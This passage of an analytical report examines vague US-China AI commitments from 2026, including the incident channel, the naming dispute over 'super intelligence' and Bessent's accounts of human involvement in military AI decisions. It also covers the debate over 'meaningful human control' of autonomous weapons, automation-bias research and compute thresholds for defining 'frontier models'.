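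The Chinese foreign ministry published an eight-point consensus that closely matches this, differing mainly in what it calls the technology. The Indian newspaper Mint reports that, under the consensus, the two sides would hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and set up a channel for AI-related incidents.

Neither government explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each would share, and according to InfoCom, the White House did not say when the channel would start operating. The duty to talk was also vague, since "by November" could mean before the month began or before it ended, and an "exchange" could be a formal session between delegations or a conversation between presidents.

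Xi's remarks on human control come from a separate document, the Chinese readout in Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). In it, he proposes that the two sides continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the abuse of AI, and says that humanity should keep control of the technology. According to the readout, Trump agreed that AI matters to the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it, but it doesn't record him agreeing about control, so the sentence on control is a unilateral statement by Xi.

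### One dialogue with two names

The White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reported. Trump was more cautious in a post quoted by Mint, writing that Xi "seemed to like" the new name.

On September 26 a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about it. The full reply is in Zhao (2026), *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*. The ministry said that China attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, that AI technology was still developing, and that all parties could discuss the matter further and "seek consensus". It neither confirmed nor denied that Xi had agreed, and it used the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence throughout. Governments seek consensus on things they haven't yet agreed on, so the reply reads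 most naturally as a polite refusal to adopt the term.

Two days later, Guo said Beijing was ready to keep talking through "the artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. So the two governments use different names for the same talks.

The names could matter because "super intelligence" has more than one meaning. Trump uses it for all AI. He complains that the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", and he wants every American government document to use the new term. But AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything, and nobody has built such a system. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used the word in roughly this sense in a November essay, quoted by the American state broadcaster VOA, about a superintelligence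 "1000x smarter" than humans.

Suppose a simple image-recognition program on a Chinese patrol drone mistakes an American survey ship for a warship, and the drone rams it. The United States asks for an explanation through the new channel. China could answer that the American fact sheet provides a channel for super intelligence incidents, and that a ship-recognition program is not super intelligence. The United States could give the same answer if an American drone rammed a Chinese ship.

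Both governments have publicly committed themselves to the wide meaning, so neither could now use the narrow one without contradicting itself. Beijing's account covers "AI-related" incidents, which plainly include a faulty image-recognition program. Trump has said publicly that super intelligence is just a better name for AI. A later American president who dropped Trump's vocabulary would have more freedom to use the narrow meaning, because researchers' use of the term would still support it.

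The scope could also become too wide for one side. Guo wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, and Chinese officials might bring up American limits on chip exports in a dialogue about AI in general. Americans could object that the talks were supposed to be about super intelligence. But both accounts mention "benefits" as well as risks, and almost anything involving AI has benefits, so the choice of name would do little to keep chips off the agenda. TAG24 reports that Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has suggested discussing chips in separate meetings for the sake of the atmosphere.

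This dispute is milder than the one over "heavy" missiles. The Soviet delegation refused the American definition, and the Soviet Union then deployed a missile that violated it. Beijing has made no such refusal, and Trump seems to want a grander name for the technology rather than a loophole. The two governments don't appear to have argued publicly about what the dialogue covers.

In the Chinese-language readout of the November meeting in Shenzhen, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi talks about artificial intelligence and Trump proposes cooperation on 超级智能, a literal translation of "super intelligence". The official English version, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026), keeps Xi's sentence but omits Trump's proposal. So Beijing is willing to print the American term in Chinese when attributing it to Trump, but has not adopted it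 as its own.

### Bessent's speech in New York

Bessent described the dialogue again on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes parts of the speech. Bessent expected the two sides to share what works in testing "advanced models" before companies release them, and in keeping "human judgment firmly in command" of AI.

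Bessent only forecast such an exchange, so a government that shared nothing would not be breaking a promise. His speech also came from only one of the two governments. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he described the channel as a way for the two governments to warn each other of *serious* AI incidents. The September fact sheet's sentence about the channel, as quoted in the Korea Times, does not include the word "serious". If the word stays, each government will have to judge whether its own incidents are serious enough to report.

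### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. In the official English readout, Xi calls on both countries to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". As in September, this is Xi's proposal, not a point of agreement. According to the readout, the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relations in general. The readout contains nothing about military decisions.

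Xi's wording changed slightly after September, though the difference is hard to see in English. In Washington, Xinhua used 管控, which combines managing with controlling, to describe the power humanity should keep over AI. In Shenzhen it used 控制, the plainer word for control. The first word is arguably looser, since Xi also uses it in the Shenzhen readout for handling disagreements that the two countries can't yet resolve. The change may mean nothing, because a readout is a summary, not a transcript.

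The White House had issued no readout that day, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan*. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have guardrails, at least on a minimal basis. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't got into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*. He said so publicly the same day, whereas in most of the arms control cases historians learned only from archives that negotiators had left a term open.

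Bessent made a much more specific claim on November 20, after returning from China. In a single interview with CNBC, he described what the leaders had agreed in three ways, which appear in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
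- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

He seems to have meant these as the same idea, but they would permit different things.

| Conduct | "Any military decisions" | "Major military actions" | Launch of a "major military operation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone chooses and attacks one truck on its own | Banned | Allowed, unless the attack counts as major | Allowed, unless the attack counts as major |
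| A general orders an offensive, and software then picks and attacks each target on its own | Banned | Disputed | Allowed |
| Software starts an offensive on its own | Banned | Banned | Banned |

The first version would be a large concession. It might even cover the automatic guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles, depending on whether their software counts as "SI". The third version would require almost nothing, because no army launches a major operation without people taking part. All three also depend on what it means for a human to be "involved", which Bessent didn't explain.

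It isn't clear how much of this Xi accepted. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference. Xi had called for human control of AI in general. Both remarks fit Bessent's account, but neither mentions military decisions. VOA confirms that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. The Epoch Times, which first published Frudd's article, asked the White House for more information and had received no reply by publication. The most likely explanation is that the leaders discussed the subject in general terms, neither objected, and Bessent then made the conversation sound more specific than it was.

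The governments could have written their understanding down. On the same day, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The three governments published versions that differed mainly in the order of the names, according to Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, which shows that Washington and Beijing could agree on common wording that week when they chose to. None of the declaration's four points concerned AI, but the omission proves little, because a declaration with Russia was not an obvious place for an understanding between the United States and China. The text they agreed on also had little force. Putin admitted that it would not compel anyone, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented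 summit* (2026).

An oral promise can bind a state under international law. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat in conversation. The court knew what the minister had promised because he had made a note of his words, but nobody has published a record of what Xi said to Trump about military AI. On the public evidence, the Shenzhen understanding is at most a political commitment, and Beijing could reasonably deny having made one.

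It is also uncertain whether the November round of the dialogue took place. VOA had expected it around or during the APEC summit, while the Korea Times thought the fact sheet referred to the presidents' own meeting. Reports from the days after the summit describe Trump and Xi's conversation but no separate session between officials. Even if there was none, both governments can claim to have kept the September promise, because two presidents talking about AI is an exchange of views in the ordinary sense.

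### The terms that actually occur

Much of the vocabulary of AI policy is missing from this record. The table gives the main terms that the two governments have used.

| Wording | Occasion | Whose words |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Lima, 2024 | Both governments, in separate readouts |
| Human control of AI in general | Washington and Shenzhen, 2026 | Xi |
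| AI or SI "incidents" | Washington, 2026 | Both governments, in separate accounts |
| "Advanced models" | New York, 2026 | Bessent |
| "Human judgment firmly in command" | New York, 2026 | Bessent |
| Humans "involved" in military decisions | CNBC interview, 2026 | Bessent |

None of the quoted passages contains the terms "meaningful human control", "frontier model" or "loss of control". Bessent came close to "loss of control" when he suggested, according to Yeni Şafak, that future talks could deal with autonomous AI agents that nobody can control. But that was one official's idea for an agenda, and Beijing has not agreed to the phrase or to anything that depends on it.

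### What would count as defection

In most of these statements, neither government gave anything up, so there is little to defect from. A government could take credit for holding a dialogue and then tell its officials to reveal nothing. This would be bad faith, but the other side would lose only some time.

An unfriendly act doesn't necessarily break an AI statement. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. In his CNBC interview, Bessent also called Chinese models "dangerous" and blamed them for cyberattacks. The Chinese government may resent both, but the United States didn't promise to supply chips or avoid criticism in any of the known AI statements. The American accusation that Chinese entities steal technology on an "industrial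 scale" may be serious, but it isn't an accusation of breaking an AI statement either.

Once the incident channel worked, however, a government could defect by receiving the other side's warnings while hiding its own accidents. It could claim that nothing had happened that counted as an incident. But some failures to report might be innocent. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need rules requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, a government might not know that it had anything to disclose.

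The Lima statement gives the clearest example of forbidden conduct, letting a computer decide to use nuclear weapons. This conduct is also among the hardest to observe, because the evidence would be inside each country's closely guarded command system, so d in the model from the Northland example would be close to zero. A government that did this would probably keep it secret rather than publicly justify it with a clever reading of "control".

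The problem with the Shenzhen understanding is c. If China deployed drones that chose and attacked targets on their own, Washington could cite only Bessent's interview, and Beijing could answer that its own readout contains no such agreement. If the United States deployed the drones, Beijing would have to quote an American official about a promise that Beijing itself had never published, and Washington could rely on the narrowest of Bessent's three versions. Neither government would need to argue about the meaning of a word, as Northland had to with "large".

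Both countries have military reasons to want this freedom. Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, announced plans on September 30 for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Neither effort conflicts with any version of the understanding so far, since people could still approve each attack. But if the understanding restricts either side, it will probably be in programs like these.

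Neither government appears to have publicly accused the other of breaking one of these AI statements, and there is no well-documented case of defection from them. This is only weak evidence that the statements restrain anyone, because most of them call only for talks, the Lima statement forbids something that neither side seems to want, and the Shenzhen understanding was only days old when the latest reports appeared. By then Bessent had already counted it among the major achievements of Trump's trip, so the American government benefited somewhat from the understanding before anyone had established what the two sides had agreed to.

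## What "human control" would require

In Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, and Bessent said humans should be "involved" in military decisions, but neither explained what a human would have to do. Diplomats have argued over similar phrases since 2013 in the debate on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without human intervention. They have gone into far more detail than Washington and Beijing, but still have not agreed on a definition.

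### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" started as a complaint about a vague promise. In March 2013 a British defense minister, Lord Astor, told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". This sounded like a decision never to use autonomous weapons, but two years earlier the Ministry of Defence had written that letting an unmanned aircraft fire using its own sensors, without human approval, would be only a small technical step and could be entirely legal.

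*Killer Robots* (2013), by the British campaign group Article 36, compared the two statements and argued that a promise of "human control" rules out almost nothing, because a person always sets some limits on a weapon's mission. The group asked instead for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The operator would need to know enough about the target area, why the object had been suggested as a target, and what the weapon would do there. A person would have to start the attack with a positive action, and those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for it. Article 36 (2015) later added that control must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

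Others who adopted the phrase often dropped its last three words. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that the short version could refer to control over a weapon system, over its critical functions, or over each attack. An officer who sends a drone on a week-long patrol arguably controls the weapon, but may know nothing about the attacks it makes on the fifth day.

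By 2016 campaigners were also using "meaningful human control" to define what they wanted to ban. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, a 2016 memorandum by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard law clinic IHRC, describes fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without such control. The scope of the proposed ban therefore depended on what this vague phrase meant.

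### The UN text of September 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties, which include the United States and China, decide by consensus, so any one can block a text. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons there since 2017.

The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States "should" ensure this by limiting a weapon's types of targets, area, duration and number of attacks, and by preventing the weapon from significantly changing its own mission. They should also ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. Because of that "and/or", a drone that destroys itself after six hours might meet the standard even if nobody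 could deactivate it in the first hour.

"Context-appropriate" raised the larger question of whether people could exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had put that question to governments in June 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. If indirect control is acceptable, an officer who draws a box on a map and sets a time limit may already have done enough.

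Governments adopted a final, non-binding report in early September 2026. It keeps a requirement for human control and judgment, but in the final week it lost references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for the cuts. The United States had sought flexibility on exercising human judgment, according to a Reuters story in Asharq Al-Awsat, *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* (2026).

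The cuts matter for what control means. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) had described users' understanding of how a system works as a key component of meaningful human control. The chair told a later meeting that the report still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and likely effects. But an officer can know that a missile will destroy a truck without knowing why the software chose that truck.

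The word order also changed. The phrase in the draft was "human judgement and control", but the Turkish delegation referred to "control and human judgment", according to an automatic United Nations transcript of the last day. In the new order, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control", so a government could argue that limits built into the software count as control. Human Rights Watch reads the requirement as human control, which is surely what most delegations meant.

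Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that it read the references to control and human judgment as setting no new legal standard and not requiring constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. This is a unilateral statement, like the American definition of a "heavy" missile, and Türkiye can cite it later.

The delegations also fought over which weapons the text covers. It describes a system that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, but exempts attacks on a "specific group of targets" that people have chosen. Bangladesh wanted "group of specific targets", which would require a person to pick out each one. Ireland called the exception a loophole because an operator's assessment becomes more outdated the longer a weapon stays in the air, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026),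 a transcript of that debate. The chair kept the wording but recorded an understanding that people must have identified the group themselves, such as a particular formation, so "any tank in this valley" would not qualify.

In November the parties met in Geneva to decide what to do with the report. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument over the next two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations, but in Geneva any opponent could block them because decisions required consensus. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots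 agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

### The American and Chinese standards

The American military's standard comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't mention "meaningful human control" or require a person to approve each attack. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the American government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation.

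The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States said it had written this definition to describe weapons such as Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles and has been in use for decades. The classification also depends on how people use a weapon. In a 2020 statement, the United States gave the example of a missile that can recognize tanks. The missile is semi-autonomous if an operator fires it at a tank he has identified, but autonomous if he sends it to circle over an area and find tanks by itself.

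China's standard appears in a working paper that it gave the expert group in 2022, building on a position from 2018. It divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and gives the unacceptable ones five basic characteristics:

- lethality, meaning a sufficient lethal payload
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the entire process of carrying out a task
- "impossibility for termination", meaning that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started
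- indiscriminate killing, regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
- evolution, meaning that the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect

The natural reading is that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. Suppose a drone hunts people in a city for a whole day, chooses every target itself and gets better at finding them as it goes. If its crew can shut it down, it lacks the third characteristic and falls outside the ban, even if nobody is monitoring it. A drone that could not be stopped would also fall outside the ban if it reliably distinguished soldiers from civilians.

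Chinese diplomats could reply that the paper says the characteristics are "not limited to" these five, and that it requires acceptable weapons to always be under human control and comply with the law of war. An off switch alone might therefore not make a weapon acceptable. But then the drone would be neither acceptable nor unacceptable, and the paper doesn't explain what control involves beyond the ability to suspend the weapon at any time.

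No general is likely to want a weapon that kills indiscriminately and ignores orders to stop, so a ban limited to such weapons would restrict China very little. The American standard restricts the Pentagon little too, since the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. China names a few things that would be forbidden but defines them extremely narrowly, whereas the United States describes a duty that covers all its weapons but sets no minimum standard.

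### What a definition could specify

A commitment to human control could answer five separate questions. The table shows how far each text goes.

| Question | Article 36 (2013) | Directive 3000.09 | China (2022) | UN draft (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which decision must be human? | Each individual attack | "The use of force" | Not specified | Use and effects of the weapon |
| When must the person act? | When the attack starts | Not fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed |
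| What information and time must they have? | Context, reasons for the target, likely effects; no minimum time | Training and understandable controls; no minimum time | Not specified | Enough to anticipate effects; no minimum time |
| Can they refuse or stop it? | Attack needs a positive action | Operators can deactivate the system | Must be able to suspend it at any time | Timely deactivation, or the weapon disables itself |
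| Who answers for the result? | Those who assess the information and carry out the attack | Those who authorize, direct or operate the weapon | Not specified | States and individuals |

A government could meet the requirement in one row without meeting the requirement in another. For example, a person can have the formal power to refuse but no time to use it, or plenty of time but no information except what the machine supplies. None of the four texts sets a minimum time for the person to decide.

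### Eight seconds to approve

Suppose software analyzes video from a dozen drones and marks vehicles it classifies as enemy trucks. For each vehicle, an officer sees a still picture and a confidence score, and has eight seconds to press "approve" or "reject". Over an hour he approves 200 strikes and rejects three.

This fails Article 36's standard. The officer takes a positive action, but he does little more than press a button when a computer prompts him, because he doesn't know why the software picked each truck or what is around it.

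Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon would have a good argument that the system is only semi-autonomous. The directive lets software find potential targets and present them to an operator, as long as the operator decides which ones to select. Sari (2026) points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a person has to make the choice, but it doesn't specify how much thought the choice requires. Critics could answer that eight seconds doesn't allow an appropriate level of judgment, and the Pentagon could reply that it does for trucks on a battlefield.

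Under China's five characteristics, the system is clearly not unacceptable. A person intervenes in every attack, and can stop.

The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* explains that an autonomous weapon differs from a decision-support tool in being able to select a target without human intervention. If the officer has to approve each strike, the system looks like a decision-support tool, so the UN text's requirements for human control may not apply to it. A nominal human decision would then exempt the system from rules meant to make human decisions meaningful. Under the chair's recorded understanding, the text covers whatever a system is *capable* of doing, which limits this exemption. If the army can switch off the approval step and let the software fire on its own, the system is covered even while the officer is approving strikes. The system probably isn't covered if engineers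 have made approval a permanent part of it.

The American or Chinese government could defend this arrangement as human control and say, in Bessent's phrase, that a human was involved. Its rival would see the burned trucks but not the eight seconds. In the model from the Northland example, d might be high for the strikes but close to zero for the eight seconds, the fact that would settle whether this was human control.

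### How often people overrule a machine

Whether the officer's approval means anything depends partly on how often people in his position catch the software's mistakes. Psychologists have measured the tendency to follow a machine too readily, called automation bias, in several settings.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, students with it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid recommended something that reliable instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

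Experts do better, but they are still often wrong when the software is. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20 percent of the time, and the most experienced 46 percent. If the officer performed like the most experienced radiologists, and ten of the trucks the software flagged were civilian, he would still approve five or six of them.

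Holbrook and colleagues came closer to the officer's situation in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants looked briefly at images, decided whether each showed an enemy or civilians, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. They usually changed their answer when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent. The participants were not soldiers and knew that nobody would die.

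During the Iraq War in 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado aircraft that its system had wrongly classified as a missile, killing both crew members. The British inquiry reported that Patriot crews had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

Other studies found less deference. In two Dutch experiments with 605 and 904 people, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. People who knew very little about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little more trusted it too much, and those who knew the most were more balanced. Deference therefore varies, and training probably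 reduces it.

None of these studies tested trained targeting officers under real conditions, so their percentages can't be applied directly to them. But the studies do show that a person's approval is weak evidence that they would have caught a mistake. The officer's three rejections out of 203 could mean that he would approve almost anything, or that the software is nearly always right.

### A nuclear order

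Even with nuclear weapons, which seem simpler because both governments said in Lima that humans should control the decision to use them, an AI system could influence that decision. Suppose a president gives the order in person, no computer can launch anything, and he has six minutes to decide. An AI system estimates a 94 percent chance that 200 missiles are on their way and generates three options for retaliation, none of which is to wait.

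In the Lima wording, "the decision" could mean the final order or the whole process that leads to it. Under the first reading, this is human control. Under the second, a machine has made much of the decision, since it determined what the president believes is happening and what he can do about it. The texts on autonomous weapons don't help much. Because the president has intervened, the system lacks the autonomy described in China's list and in the UN text's definition of an autonomous weapon. Only Article 36's requirements would clearly raise doubts, because the president can't tell why the system reached its conclusion, but Article 36 wrote them for other weapons.

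The United States has used broader language on its own. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. "Informing" seems to cover the warning and the options the president receives. But an officer who only forwards a machine's alert is arguably in the loop, so this wording also leaves open how much human judgment is required before the president decides.

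The narrow reading has a serious argument for it. American and Soviet leaders relied on satellites, radars and computers for warning throughout the Cold War, and nobody concluded that they had lost control of their weapons. A rule against any machine input would ban systems that the United States and China have had for decades. Better software could also prevent false alarms.

The older arrangement was safer because people could sometimes check the machine against other evidence. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to consist of only five missiles and partly because ground radars had not confirmed it. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. One good decision doesn't show how often people would repeat it, but Petrov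 had a second source of information and a reason to doubt the first. If one AI system combined the satellite and radar data and presented a single confident answer, his successor would have no separate source to check and no reason to doubt the answer.

### The case for leaving the term open

Diplomats have good reasons for not answering all five questions. Because 128 governments had to accept the text, insisting on a strict definition would probably have left them with no text at all. Ireland, which wanted strong rules, told the expert group that it was futile to try to agree on an exact, watertight characterization before negotiations, and doubted that such language exists.

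A precise rule can also be wrong for some weapons. If a person had to study every target for a minute, a ship could not use its Phalanx gun to stop a missile that arrives in twenty seconds. But a minute may be far too little time to study an apartment building before bombing it. "Context-appropriate" and "appropriate" allow for that difference, and an honest commander could apply either term sensibly.

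A rule written in 2013 against weapons that fire by themselves would not have covered software that generates target lists for humans to approve. But a general duty of human control at least gives critics a basis for objecting to such software.

These are strong arguments for starting with an open term, especially where the alternative is no agreement. They are weaker if each government also decides what the term means for its own forces. Russia has asked for this. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a September meeting, its delegate called human control important for compliance with the law and said that states should decide on its "specific forms and methods". Austria warned at the same meeting about a myriad of national interpretations. With a flexible standard and no outside judge, any government that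 employs the eight-second officer can declare its system compliant.

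## What would count as a "frontier model"

If the United States and China turned Bessent's forecast about testing "advanced models" into a promise, they would have to decide which models it covered. Policymakers usually call the most advanced ones "frontier models", but *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed definition. Some definitions compare a model with the best existing ones. Others set a threshold for training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

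### Definitions in law and policy

California has the simplest definition. Its 2025 law on advanced AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output and can adapt to many tasks. A model that can only recognize ships in satellite pictures would not qualify, however much computing power was used to train it.

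The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same words. The governor signed this version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The version she had signed three months earlier required a computing cost of more than $100 million as well as 10^26 operations, and it also covered smaller models that learned from a frontier model, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed the cost requirement and the provision on smaller models.

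The European Union's AI Act instead defines "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which have "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the California figure. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, according to its *General FAQ*. The European threshold therefore doesn't settle a model's status, whereas California counts any foundation model above its threshold as a frontier model, even long after better models have overtaken it.

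Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on "dual-use foundation models". It set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one for models trained mainly on biological data. The order didn't define "frontier model" either, though both state laws use its 10^26 threshold. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of AI companies, including the Chinese company Zhipu AI, signed voluntary safety commitments that define frontier AI only by comparison with other models. According to *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, the definition covers highly capable general-purpose models or systems that perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models.

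China appears to have no official definition of this kind in force. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public and require a security assessment if a service could sway public opinion or mobilize people, regardless of how much compute was used in training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) mentions that frontier AI bills have been proposed in China, the United States and Britain. Chinese researchers do use the term. In 2025, for example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk framework for "frontier AI" that sets warning lines for dangerous capabilities.

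| Source | Term it defines | Test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | In force from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Matches the most advanced models; presumed above 10^25 FLOP | In force |
| US executive order, 2023 | Dual-use foundation model | Dangerous capabilities; interim reporting line at 10^26 operations | Rescinded in 2025 |
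| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Frontier AI | Matches or exceeds the most advanced models | Voluntary |

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, calls "frontier model" a moving label that European and American state laws tie to compute. The two American state laws do this, but the European law applies its compute threshold to a different term, and the Commission expects the level of ability that term describes to keep rising.

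### One model, two answers

For large language models, engineers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute. N is the number of active parameters, the adjustable numbers the model uses to process each piece of text. D is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in the training run. The factor is 6 because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program calculates how to correct the model.

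A model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is almost ten times the European threshold and 4 percent below the Californian one.

Suppose the United States and China promise to test their "frontier models" for dangerous abilities before release but don't define the term. An American company then releases an untested model that is above the European threshold but below California's. Washington can cite California's law to say that the model isn't a frontier model, and Beijing can cite the European threshold to say that it obviously is. If a Chinese company had released the model, the two governments could swap arguments. One government could also test such a model while the other did not, and both could claim to be complying.

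Writing 10^26 into the agreement would remove that dispute, but others would remain. The formula in the Commission's guidelines uses the total number of parameters and is offered only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many developers now build mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. If the example model had 1.6 trillion parameters and activated 400 billion for each token, putting the total into the formula would give 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, well over the threshold.

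The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent. A company that honestly reported 9.6 × 10^25 under that rule might have used up to about 1.25 × 10^26. The California law doesn't mention a margin of error.

A company can also calculate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. A foreign government might estimate the number of chips in a data center, but the other figures are mostly in the company's logs. An analyst who assumed that the chips ran at 50 percent of peak speed, when they really ran at 30 percent, would overstate the compute by two thirds.

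Analysts already disagree about whether any model meets California's 10^26 threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that none does and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. The research group Epoch AI estimates that some models exceed it. Brookings is probably wrong about the size of the gap, since 10^26 is only ten times the European threshold, which tens of models were expected to pass in 2026. But if analysts can disagree this much about which models meet a threshold in a published law, rival governments could easily do the same.

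### What the number leaves open

A threshold for "training" depends on when training is considered to end. After the main training run, developers usually fine-tune a model on narrower material and use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training program rewards good attempts. California and New York count the computing used in these later stages. If the developer of the example model added reinforcement learning that used 5 percent as much computing as the original run, the total would rise to about 1.01 × 10^26 operations, and the model would become a frontier model. A treaty that mentioned only "the training run" would leave it below the threshold.

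Ordinary fine-tuning usually adds too little compute to matter for the count, typically less than 1 percent of the compute of the main run according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). But its effect on what the model can do may be much larger than its share of the total. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi concluded from figures OpenAI published in late 2026 that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after the main run and the shift to models that reason step by step. GPT-4.5, which was simply larger, was the exception.

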